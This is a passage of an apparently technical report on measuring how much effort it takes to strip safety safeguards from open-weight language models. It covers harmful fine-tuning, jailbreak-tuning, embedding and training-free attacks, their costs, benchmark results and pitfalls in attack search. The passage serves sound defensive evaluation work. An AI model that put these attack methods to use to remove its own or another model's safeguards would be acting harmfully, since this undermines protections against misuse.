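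Even at a fixed batch size, the number of steps depends on details that don't affect the model's answers. Language models compute how much attention to give each earlier word by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Doubling all the weights that produce the queries and halving those that produce the keys leaves the products, and therefore every answer, unchanged. But it changes how fine-tuning proceeds, because the size of each weight affects how far an update moves the model. Rosati and colleagues rescaled a 6.9-billion-parameter model in this way by a factor of 24, and the median attack then took 225 updates instead of 125 to reach 60% accuracy on its training questions. The rescaling needs one pass over the weights and no training, so a developer could use it to make a model look more resistant, and an attacker could undo it just as easily. Their experiment used plain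 gradient descent, and other training methods may react differently.

The number of distinct examples, ignoring repeats, reflects a different cost, that of obtaining data. *Deep Ignorance* argues that an attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing, code and expertise to run thousands more at very little extra cost, but that good data may be a real bottleneck. If so, the 9,000 distinct examples in Zloczower and colleagues' attack are a better measure of a safeguard's strength than the attack's 3,375 steps, at least in fields where harmful examples are hard to write. Counting examples doesn't measure their quality, which also matters.

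Tokens are better than examples for measuring the amount of training, because examples vary in length. Token counts still aren't quite comparable between models, since model families split text differently. Testers also need to say which tokens they count. In their plots, Zloczower and colleagues count only tokens in the harmful answers, because the attack trains on those, but the model also has to process the requests.

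### From steps to dollars

Measuring in compute allows comparison between models of different sizes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation that running a model with N parameters takes 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about twice that, or 4N FLOP per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP in total.

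Zloczower and colleagues' attack had 3,375 steps of eight examples, each cut off at 512 tokens. That is at most

3,375 × 8 × 512 = 13.8 million tokens.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the compute is at most about

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (13.8 × 10^6) = 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP.

This is somewhat too high for an attack with LoRA, which skips part of the backward pass because most of the weights stay fixed. A single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, can perform about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second if the software keeps it busy. At that speed the whole attack takes 28 minutes.

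Buyers of H100 time were paying $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was $3.53. At these prices, the attack costs between $1.26 and $1.63. Short examples in small batches may well leave the chip idle much of the time, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the attack would cost $13 to $16.

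| Unit | Zloczower and colleagues' attack | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3,375 | Examples per step |
| Distinct examples | 9,000 | Their length and quality, and how often the attack repeats them |
| Tokens | At most 13.8 million | Size of the model |
| FLOP | At most about 6.6 × 10^17 | Data, skill and failed attempts |
| Money | $1.26 to $1.63 for computing | The same, and changes in prices |
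| Search trials | 3 learning rates | Cost of each trial |
| Expertise | Running a standard fine-tuning program | No agreed scale |

A cost in money is the easiest for a policymaker to understand, but it goes out of date as GPU prices change. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. An attacker renting at the March price would have paid almost 40% more for the same attack on the same model. A claim in FLOP stays valid, and readers can convert it to money at the current price.

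The same arithmetic gives a rough ceiling on the attacker's cost. If a developer trained this model on 10 trillion tokens, repeating that training would take 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 330,000 hours on one H100, and cost around $900,000. That is more than 700,000 times the cost of the fine-tuning attack, so a safeguard could raise the attacker's cost by about that factor before retraining became cheaper, unless a comparable model without the safeguard were available.

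Searching for settings that work can easily cost more than the successful run. An attacker who ran 50 trials of this length, as in Henderson and colleagues' experiment, would pay about $63 at the lower price, while someone who copied the winning settings would pay $1.26.

### Compute-aware tests of prompt attacks

Researchers who study *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests without changing its weights, have had the same problem with units. They usually report the share of requests that succeed within a fixed number of queries. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare a model that complies at once with one that complies on the tenth attempt. Both have a 100% success rate within ten queries, though the second takes ten times the effort.

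They instead plotted success against cumulative FLOP, including the compute used by the model that judges the answers and by any second model that writes the attacker's prompts. From each curve they read off C@0.5, the average compute per prompt at which half of the requests have succeeded. C@0.5 is C(h) for a single attack, with success rate in place of harmfulness. They tested ten models with three kinds of attack: ready-made prompt templates, rewriting by another language model, and a search that uses the target's gradients.

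Success rates understated the effect of model size. The templates succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and on 94% against the 7-billion-parameter version, but C@0.5 nearly tripled, from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion FLOP. With the gradient search, C@0.5 rose twentyfold, from 20 to 400 trillion FLOP.

That twentyfold rise overstates how much more resistant the larger model is. Most of the rise comes from its size. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so each query takes about 15 times as much compute whether or not its safeguards are harder to get past. Total compute shows what an attack requires, but testers have to compare models of the same size to find out how much of it is due to the safeguard.

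Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Under the rewriting attack, the two curves crossed, with the ordinary model safer at low compute budgets and the safety-trained model safer at high ones. Under the gradient search, the safety-trained model was less safe throughout. It reached 50% at 189 trillion FLOP, while the ordinary model never did. The compute needed to breach the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between categories of harm, and cybercrime was among those that needed less. An average over all categories can therefore obscure the ones that are easier to breach.

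Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded C@0.5 as infinite when a model stayed below 50%. Their attacks stopped after ten queries, so "more than the budget tested" would be more accurate. They also acknowledge that FLOP counts omit practical limits such as memory speed, and that none of their attacks adapted to a particular defence.

A common unit makes it possible to compare an attacker's options. The breach that used the most compute in their main results took 521 trillion FLOP per prompt, using the gradient search on an 8-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuning attack in the worked example uses as much compute as jailbreaking about 1,300 prompts this way. Jailbreaking therefore takes less compute for an attacker with only a few questions, but after fine-tuning, the attacker can ask as many as they like.

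### Scoring expertise and other kinds of effort

FLOP don't measure how skilled an attacker has to be. Smart-card testers have long had this problem, because breaking into a bank card's chip may take a laboratory, a specialist and a supply of cards to destroy. They add up points for each kind of effort under the Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of computer products. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) contains the version of this points system for Europe's certification scheme.

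Testers score each attack twice, once for *identification* (working out the attack and showing that it succeeds) and once for *exploitation* (repeating it on another card by following the instructions). Each score counts elapsed time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, the number of cards needed, equipment, and access to special test samples. Suppose an expert needs three weeks and specialised equipment to develop an attack. Identification then scores 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 points. If a proficient technician can repeat the attack within a day on similar equipment, exploitation adds 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. The total of 20 is in the 16 to 20 band, so the card resists only attackers with "Basic" potential. The top band, "High", starts at 31.

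Open-weight models would score poorly on this scale. Attackers need only public information and one copy of the model. ENISA classes a high-end graphics card as standard equipment, worth one point. The rules also generally award no points for exploitation if the first attacker has extracted a master key that works on every smart card, and uploading a model without its safeguards has much the same effect. If a team of experts in several fields needed more than four months on such a graphics card to remove a safeguard, the attack would score 7 + 6 + 1 = 14, which is too low for any rating.

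Industry experts agreed on the points by judgement, and an attack with 20 points isn't twice as hard as one with 10, so nobody can calculate a cost multiplier from them. ENISA also expects to revise its equipment lists as tools become cheaper. Developers of open-weight models can still separate finding an attack from repeating it, and use physical units instead of points. They would report the number of trials, the total compute and the skills involved for the first attacker. For everyone else, they would report the cost of one run with known settings, or of a download if somebody has already published the result.

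## Choosing the attacks and counting the search for them

A curve drawn from a single attack may be a poor guide to how a safeguard holds up against others. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* tested a version of Llama-3-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology and scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions, close to guessing. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised the score only to 28%, so a curve drawn from prompts alone would have been almost flat. The best of six attacks on the weights or activations raised it to 66%, near the original model's 70%.

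Testers can guard against this by running several attacks and plotting, at each budget, the highest harmfulness that any of them reaches while the model stays above the capability floor. The result is the *worst-case curve*, the measured counterpart of H(b). Here is an invented example with a breach threshold of 0.3:

| Minutes on one GPU | Editing activations | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Worst case |
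|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.71 (below capability floor) | 0.55 |

Three teams that each ran one of these attacks would find the first breach at one, ten and 100 minutes, each correct for its own attack. No single attack produces the whole worst-case curve, because editing activations is strongest at first and LoRA then overtakes it. Full fine-tuning has the highest score in the table, but that score doesn't count because the attack has ruined the model by then.

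The attacks need to be measured in a common unit. Compute or GPU time usually works, but training steps don't, because editing activations involves none. Adding another attack to the set can only raise the worst-case curve or leave it unchanged.

### Which attacks to include

A reasonable set covers these classes:

- *Harmful fine-tuning* on harmful requests and compliant answers. Testers should try both full fine-tuning and LoRA, since either can turn out stronger.
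- *Benign fine-tuning* on harmless text. This covers developers who weaken a safeguard by accident, and attackers who have no harmful examples.
- *Data variants*, such as harmful examples in another language, harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, or examples that tie compliance to a particular way of phrasing the request.
- *Changes to activations* while the model runs.
- *Attacks without training*, which include prompts and direct edits to the weights.

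Testers don't have to run every published attack, because many of them exploit the same weaknesses. *Model Tampering Attacks* tested 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had undergone unlearning. Three factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked, and attacks with similar algorithms tended to succeed on the same models. Harmful fine-tuning was an exception, as its variants differed a good deal from one another. Testers can therefore reasonably run one or two attacks from most classes and several kinds of harmful fine-tuning. However, all 65 models came from the same original, and the groupings might differ for other base models.

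Mixing classes also helps testers estimate the danger from attacks they haven't tried. The same experiments used the results of four attacks to predict how well the strongest prompt-based attack would work. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 when all four were prompt-based and 0.83 when they could include tampering. The best combinations usually drew on more than one class.

Two testers can also get different results from nominally the same attack, as Qi and colleagues found when they re-tested TAR with small changes to the fine-tuning. An evaluation therefore covers a class of attack only as thoroughly as the testers have searched the attack's settings.

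### The point at zero training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, report that attacks without training raised success rates on safeguarded models from below 10% (with one exception) to between 16% and 96%. A curve plotted against training steps therefore needs a point at zero steps for the most harmful result attackers can get without training. If that point is already above the breach threshold, the safeguard's breach cost in steps is zero, even if it withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

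The problem extends beyond the defences that Kuo and colleagues tested. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* finds that training-free attacks greatly increase harmful answers from three other open-weight models, including one whose developers had built safety into its initial training. It recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

An attack that involves no training still uses compute. For their strongest attack, Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 settings per model and counted a request as answered if any of them produced a harmful answer. On an axis that measures compute, the attack's point therefore belongs somewhat to the right of zero.

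### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put many models through the same set of attacks. They tested 21 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against nine attacks:

- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful examples
- fine-tuning on harmful examples translated into French
- three kinds of *jailbreak-tuning*, which trains the model to comply when a request comes with a particular cue
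- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless text
- an *embedding attack*, which leaves the weights alone and optimises the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

The researchers ran 40 trials of each of the eight fine-tuning attacks on every model, varying settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps (16 to 1,024), for a total of 6,720 runs. They discarded every trial that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value and reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest.

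All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and the strongest attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning. An earlier version of the benchmark used far fewer harmful examples, and its lowest worst-case score was 0.68. Hossain and colleagues also attacked models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but they cut the search to 30 trials for these. A slightly lower score for one of these models may only mean that they searched less.

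The defended models show why the maximum matters more than the average. In the earlier version, a defence called Triplet, which reshapes how the model represents harmful requests internally, lowered the average score across malicious attacks from 0.77 to about 0.52. But it lowered the maximum by only 0.01, so an attacker who can choose the attack would do almost as well against the defended model. The improvement in the average also shrank when the attacks became stronger in the newer version, where the defended model averaged 0.70 and the undefended one 0.76. The newer averages come from a different automated grader, but the undefended model's average hardly changed between versions, so the grader is unlikely to explain much of the shrinkage.

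TAR did better on harmfulness, averaging 0.41 under the newer attacks, but the defended model was badly damaged before any attack. It scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, while Triplet and the other ready-made defended models scored at least 40%. It lost some points because it often failed to name a letter when asked for one, but a more forgiving grader raised its score only to 24%. Because the capability limit is relative, an attack on TAR could leave the model with a score of about 16% and still count as a success. Guessing gives about 10%, since most questions have ten options. TAR's harmfulness scores are therefore hard to compare with those of other defenses.

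In Hossain and colleagues' own reimplementations, the defences CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro scores from about 40% to about 8% without any attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data did similar damage, so CTRL's method may not be the cause. Either way, low harmfulness after an attack on such a model would be very weak evidence of tamper resistance.

Loosening the capability limit makes the attacks look stronger. In the earlier version, allowing a 20% loss instead of 10% raised the harmfulness of some models, including Triplet and three sizes of Qwen3, by at least ten percentage points. With no limit, some of the models that scored as most harmful were useless. One defended version of Llama-3-8B fell from 40% on MMLU-Pro to zero under full fine-tuning. A worst-case score can depend heavily on the capability limit, so testers should show results for more than one limit.

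### What a single maximum leaves out

TamperBench shows that all of these models can be breached within its budget, but not how much of that budget the attacker needs. A score of 0.80 might come from a run of 16 steps or one of 1,024, a 64-fold difference, and the attacker might have found that run on the second trial or the thirty-ninth. Two models with the same maximum score could therefore have very different breach costs, as defences A and B did in the example at the start.

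The published maxima also can't show how harmfulness depends on the amount of data, because every fine-tuning attack used 1,350 examples. A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B gives some idea. With 64 harmful examples, the best of 70 LoRA trials scored around 0.63, and letting the search choose among more training algorithms didn't raise that score. With 3,000 examples, the best trials scored around 0.70.

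Other features of the search probably make the maxima too low. The search program looks for settings that increase harmfulness, and Hossain and colleagues apply the capability limit only afterwards, so some of the 40 trials may be spent refining attacks that wreck the model. They did not search for settings for the embedding attack, because a single run costs seven or eight times as much as a fine-tuning run. They could have tried about five versions of it for the cost of 40 fine-tuning trials.

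The capability limit is noisy too. Hossain and colleagues scored MMLU-Pro on 140 questions to save computing. For a model that gets 44% right, the standard error is about 4.2 percentage points, nearly as large as a 10% relative loss, which is 4.4 points. Asking the same questions before and after the attack removes some of this noise, but chance still decides whether some borderline attacks stay within the limit.

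Much of the missing information may already exist. TamperBench logs the settings of each trial and scores the resulting model, so its users can work out without any new runs how the best result grew with the number of steps or trials.

### Turning a sweep into a curve

Suppose that one configuration in 40 breaches a safeguard, and that an attacker picks configurations at random. Each trial fails with probability 39/40, so the chance that at least one of ten trials succeeds is

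1 − (39/40)^10 = 0.22.

The attacker needs 28 trials for a 50% chance of success and 91 for a 90% chance. A tester who reports only the cost of the successful run leaves out the cost of the failed trials before it.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, extended this reasoning from success and failure to scores. They were worried about researchers who compared language models after tuning some of them much more than others. Their method takes one sweep of random trials and estimates how well the best of n trials would do on average:

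expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n].

The sum runs over the distinct scores v in the sweep. P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and P(V < v) is the share that scored less than v. The best of n trials scores at most v only if all n do, which has probability P(V ≤ v)^n. Subtracting P(V < v)^n, the probability that all n score below v, leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v.

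To use the formula for tampering, testers have to decide how to score trials that push the model below the capability floor. An attacker would throw such a model away and keep the original, so these trials should get the original model's harmfulness score.

Suppose a sweep of 40 trials produced 30 scores of 0.05, six of 0.20, three of 0.40 and one of 0.70. The formula then gives the third column of this table:

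| Trials | Chance of finding the 0.70 configuration | Expected best, original formula | Expected best, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 22% | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 40% | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 64% | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The last column uses a correction by Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), who proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original formula's estimates are too low on average. The original formula treats the n trials as draws from the sweep with replacement, so the same trial can come up twice. Drawing without replacement raises the chance that ten trials include the successful one from 22% to 25%. In tamper tests, the original formula favours the defender because it understates what the attacker will find.

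An average can mislead when one configuration does far better than the rest. After ten trials the expected score is about 0.4, but roughly one attacker in four or five has a model that scores 0.70. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) prefer the median, the score that half of all searches would beat. For a safeguard with a fixed breach threshold, the probability of a breach within n trials is more useful than the average or the median, because the danger comes from the attackers who do well.

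Either formula can be badly wrong if the sweep is small. One success in 40 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 0.06% to 13%. The chance of at least one success in ten new trials could therefore be anywhere from less than 1% to about 76%. Lourie and colleagues developed confidence bands that cover the whole curve, and found that putting an upper limit on the curve for the first k trials, at 80% confidence, takes a sweep of about 6.25k trials. At that ratio, a sweep of 40 gives an upper limit for only the first six. A defender needs the upper limit because it shows how bad the outcome could plausibly be. Dodge and colleagues make no claims about searches longer than the sweep.

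All of these methods assume that the trials are independent random draws, so their formulas don't apply directly to TamperBench, whose search program uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. This guided search finds strong attacks faster. Testers who want a curve over trials can run a random sweep to get it and a guided search to find the maximum.

The result also depends on the range of settings searched. If testers include learning rates that nobody competent would try, most random trials fail and the safeguard looks hard to break. Conversely, Lourie and colleagues note that any model looks easy to tune if the range is small enough. Testers should therefore publish the range they searched and how they chose it, even if they withhold the settings that worked.

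Multiplying the number of trials by the average compute or money spent on each converts the horizontal axis to that unit. At the lower price in the earlier worked example, running 40 trials of each of eight attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $400, which is still a small sum.

### Who pays for the search

The case for including the search in every attacker's cost is that good settings may not transfer between models, and attackers may not share what they find. Every attacker may also have to search again if the developer changes the safeguard in the next release.

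However, later attackers can reuse published settings, and Kuo and colleagues' results suggest how much searching that saves. They attacked SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general abilities, with requests from the AdvBench collection. One setting picked at random succeeded on 4% of the requests, and 20 random settings together succeeded on 49%. A single setting that had done well on other requests succeeded on 84%.

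Copying the best setting doesn't always work so well. On HarmBench, another collection of requests, the setting that did best on the earlier requests succeeded on only 8%, though the best five together reached 90%. A later attacker may therefore need to try a short list of settings, but still far fewer than the 96 in the full search.

Attackers can also share the modified model when weights are open, so the search is best treated as a cost to the first attacker only. The search cost affects how soon someone breaks the safeguard, while the cost of a single run or a download determines how many people can benefit afterwards. Testers can report both by drawing one curve that includes the search and another that starts from known settings.

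Whichever curve they draw, testers have to search as hard for attack settings on the defended model as on the undefended reference. Settings that work best on the undefended model may do poorly on the defended one, and a tester who reuses them will overstate the cost multiplier. The same risk arises when developers tune a defence. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences over 30 trials each, scoring every version against an attack whose settings came from a search on the undefended model. That is a practical way to choose between versions of a defence, but the final test needs a new search, because real attackers will tune their settings to the released model.

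## Running the attacks and drawing the curve

To draw a cost curve, a tester runs an ordinary fine-tuning attack and saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, along the way. The tester then measures each checkpoint's harmfulness and general capability separately. Zloczower and colleagues did this for 84 attacks. Their procedure is easy to copy, but it has several weaknesses that most testers will run into.

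### The experiment

Zloczower and colleagues started with four open-weight chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They applied six defences to each:

- *Vaccine* trains the model to keep refusing while small disturbances shift its activations.
- *VAA* disturbs the weights instead, and gives more attention to the kinds of training example on which the model does worst.
- *SAM-unlearning* unlearns harmful answers in a way that is meant to survive small changes to the weights.
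- *Booster* simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the model for improving at the harmful task.
- *CTRAP* also simulates one harmful step, then trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation.
- *SDD* trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later harmful fine-tuning should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

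They then attacked the 24 defended models and the four undefended originals by fine-tuning them with LoRA on the same 9,000 harmful examples. They attacked each model at three learning rates, for a total of 84 runs, 72 of them on defended models. Each run lasted 3,375 steps.

Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints per run, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 22 steps and so on up to 3,375, with each step count roughly 1.5 times the previous one. At every checkpoint, the model answered 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the attack data, and the StrongREJECT grader scored the answers. The model also answered 600 multiple-choice questions from four general tests.

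This spacing suits breach costs that range from dozens of steps to thousands. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tested models every 100 steps up to step 500. Suppose an undefended model in that setup first exceeds the breach threshold at the step-100 test, and a defended one at the step-500 test. The undefended model was breached somewhere between steps 1 and 100 and the defended one between steps 401 and 500, so the cost multiplier could be anything from about 4 to 500. With the wider-ranging checkpoints, an undefended breach between steps 104 and 153 and a defended one between steps 718 and 1,057 would put the multiplier between 4.7 and 10.2.

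### What happened to the defences

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaged 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one. In most runs harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so the defences do not seem to have delayed the increase much either.

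Some attacks made the model both more harmful and more capable. Attacking Llama-2 defended with Vaccine at the highest learning rate raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and capability from 0.451 to 0.537, perhaps because the fine-tuning repaired some of the damage the defence had done.

Other attacks remove some of the model's capability. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. This final model would narrowly miss a capability floor of 90% of the defended model's starting score, or 0.517, but would meet a floor of 85%. The 0.016 shortfall from the 90% floor is smaller than the standard error of a capability score based on these 600 questions, which is about 0.02. An earlier checkpoint might also have been harmful enough while staying above the 90% floor.

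VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception. Harmfulness never exceeded 0.069, but the model was already much less capable at release than the undefended one. The attack at the highest learning rate lowered its capability further, from 0.425 to 0.378. VAA did worse on Qwen3, so this result may be specific to Zephyr.

These results apply to the versions of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues built. For example, they adapted SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove hazardous biological knowledge, to target harmful answers in general. They also chose the settings for four defences partly by scores on the same capability questions used in the final curves, which may make those defended models look slightly more capable than they are.

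### Why resistance fades

Zloczower and colleagues think that the defences share a weakness. They surveyed 15 defences, including the six they tested, and sorted them by purpose. *Anchoring* defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. *Self-destruction* defences let it learn but try to make its general capability collapse in the process. The training objectives behind these 15 methods follow four patterns, which they call loss templates:

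| Template | What the developer trains for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | The model stays safe after any small change to its weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | Harmful requests produce activations that resemble noise, leaving fine-tuning little to build on | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | The model still refuses, or stops working, after a short simulated attack | Booster, CTRAP, TAR, MLAC |
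| Coupling | Getting better at harmful tasks makes the model worse at everything else | SDD, SEAM |

SAM-unlearning shows the problem most clearly. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, define it as a contest between a developer who chooses the weights θ and an attacker who changes them by δ:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ L_retain(θ) ].

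L_forget is low when the model has lost the harmful knowledge, and L_retain is low when it still does well on other tasks. The number λ sets the balance between them. The attacker picks the change δ, with total size ‖δ‖ at most ρ, that does most to bring the knowledge back. The developer looks for weights that keep L_forget low even after that change.

A real attacker has no such limit. If each update moved the weights by a twentieth of ρ in roughly the same direction, the attacker would leave the protected region after about 20 steps. Protection inside the region is also only approximate, because the training method takes a single step of length ρ in the direction that raises L_forget fastest, rather than searching for the worst possible change. Fan and colleagues illustrated the need for their defence with attacks that used 20 to 60 examples for one epoch, far less training than 9,000 examples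 for three epochs.

The other templates have similar limits. Information removal acts on the model's activations before release, but fine-tuning can change those activations afterward. Look-ahead training covers only the attacks the developer simulated, and Booster and CTRAP simulate a single step. A coupling between harmful learning and capability holds for the weights the developer trained, but nothing maintains it as those weights change.

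This explains why a developer can't count on resistance beyond the attack used in training, though resistance can extend further. In Henderson and colleagues' experiment on BERT-tiny, training against 16-step attacks protected the model against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. The new curves are also weaker evidence for the explanation than they first appear, because a defence that had hardly changed the model would produce much the same curve, and Zloczower and colleagues tested no information-removal defence.

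### A checkpoint is not a short attack

An attacker who planned to stop at step 104 would have trained differently, so the checkpoint at that step of a longer run is not equivalent to the result of a 104-step attack.

Training programs usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start, which is called *warmup*, and lower it later. In these runs, the rate rose from zero over 337 steps and then declined smoothly until step 3,375, following a *cosine schedule*. Fifteen of the 21 checkpoints therefore fall within the warmup. The first is the released model itself, because the learning rate was zero at the first step. If the rate rose linearly, as is usual, the first 104 steps together amount to only about 16 steps at the peak rate. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that their early checkpoints don't show the least training an attacker would need.

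Warmup produces a flat stretch at the left of every curve, including the undefended one. It makes breach costs look too high, but it can also make a defence look less effective relative to the undefended reference. Suppose progress depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, and an undefended model breaks after the equivalent of 10 full-rate steps and a defended one after 100. During this warmup, those breaches would appear at about steps 83 and 260, so the cost multiplier would seem to be about 3 when it is really 10.

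The later decline in the learning rate causes a related problem. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) examined cosine schedules of different lengths in language model pretraining. At any given step, a model whose schedule ended there outperformed checkpoints taken partway through longer schedules. Those checkpoints therefore understated what the same amount of training could achieve.

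The simplest remedy is to run a separate attack for each budget, with its own warmup and decline. This would be far too expensive in initial training, but fine-tuning attacks are short. Separate runs for all 21 budgets would take 10,516 steps, about three times as many as the single long run. At the lower price used earlier, that would raise the computing cost of a curve from $1.26 to about $4.

For larger models, testers can save computing by keeping the learning rate constant after warmup and saving checkpoints. For each budget, they then train a short branch from a checkpoint, lowering the rate over roughly the last fifth of the budget. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* found that this method matched well-tuned cosine schedules. The 21 budgets would then take about 4,800 steps. The evidence comes from pretraining and mostly concerns how well models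 predict text, so testers should first compare a few branches with separate attacks. The best peak learning rate may also depend on the planned length of the run, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes, so testers should search for it again at several budgets.

Some attacks need learning-rate warmup, so testers have to include the schedule among the settings they search. Qi and colleagues re-ran attacks from the original evaluation of TAR, most of which had no warmup. Training on the defended model began with very large updates and a spike in the loss, which they suspect damaged the model and made the attacks unreliable. A longer warmup followed by a gradual decline largely removed the spike, and the attack then succeeded consistently. TAR's measured resistance seems to have depended partly on attackers starting too abruptly.

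### Separating steps from data

During the first epoch, each step uses eight new examples, so the number of steps and the amount of data increase together. After step 1,125, the attacker has used all 9,000 examples and only repeats them. The curve therefore doesn't show what an attacker with 100 examples could do in 1,000 steps, which is the important case if harmful data is scarce.

Earlier research doesn't settle how much repeating the training data helps an attacker. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, cite one study in which harmfulness fell slightly between one and five epochs of harmless fine-tuning, and another in which it tended to rise. In their own experiments, harmfulness rose or stayed level.

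More data doesn't always make an attack stronger. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on selected harmless examples did the most damage when the dataset was fairly small, and less as it grew. A possible reason is that the added examples were less relevant to harmful behaviour, so the quality of the data fell as the quantity increased.

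Testers can separate these effects by training on datasets of several sizes for several lengths of time. This grid shows how many times an attack with a batch size of eight goes through its data:

| Distinct examples | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 800 | – | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 8,000 | – | – | 1 | 10 |

The empty cells need no run, because the attack would stop before using all its data and so match a cell higher up. Each row shows the effect of more training on the same examples, and each column shows the effect of more examples with the same amount of training. If a model breaks after 1,000 steps on 80 examples, scarce data offers little protection. If it breaks only in the bottom row, the main obstacle may be obtaining enough examples. Each smaller dataset should be a random subset of the next larger one, so that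 quality stays about the same.

A single long run on 8,000 examples covers only the diagonal of this grid and the last cell of the bottom row. The full grid needs nine results. Testers who can't produce all nine for every learning rate can first find a good rate for each dataset size and then fill in the rest of the grid.

Plotting curves against tokens, as Zloczower and colleagues do, raises a smaller problem. Model families split text differently, so the same attack can take a different number of tokens in each family, which shifts the curve sideways. Comparing each defended model with its own undefended version largely avoids this. To compare families, testers can count examples or bytes of text instead, or convert tokens to compute.

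### One run may be lucky

Each curve in the study comes from a single run. All the attacks used the same *random seed*, the number that fixes chance events such as the order of the examples, so an unusually good or bad order would have affected every curve.

Seeds can make a considerable difference. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, one of the resulting models fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another 82%, though random sampling of the models' answers may have added to the gap. Zloczower and colleagues removed sampling randomness by always taking the model's most probable next word. Even so, we can't tell from the small differences between their six defended versions of Llama-3.1 which defence is better, and the smallest increase in the study, 0.022, may be due to chance.

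The seed's effect on breach cost can be larger still. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that, at a certain learning rate, the RepNoise defence held for three epochs with one seed, but the same attack broke it in one epoch with another. Qi and colleagues later repeated three published attacks on TAR with five seeds each. The original evaluation had reported two of these attacks as complete failures, but the best run of each attack recovered over 60% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, close to the undefended model.

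*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined defences for image classifiers, recommends repeating any attack that starts from a random point. For fine-tuning, testers can run at least five seeds, plot every curve and use the highest for the worst case. Even five seeds can miss a successful attack. If one seed in five breaks the safeguard, all five runs will fail to break it about a third of the time.

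The first attacker's budget should also include repeated runs, like any other search. If a 1,000-step attack works with one seed in five, that attacker needs 5,000 steps on average to succeed, so plotting the best of five runs at 1,000 steps would understate the steps needed.

### Curves that fall again

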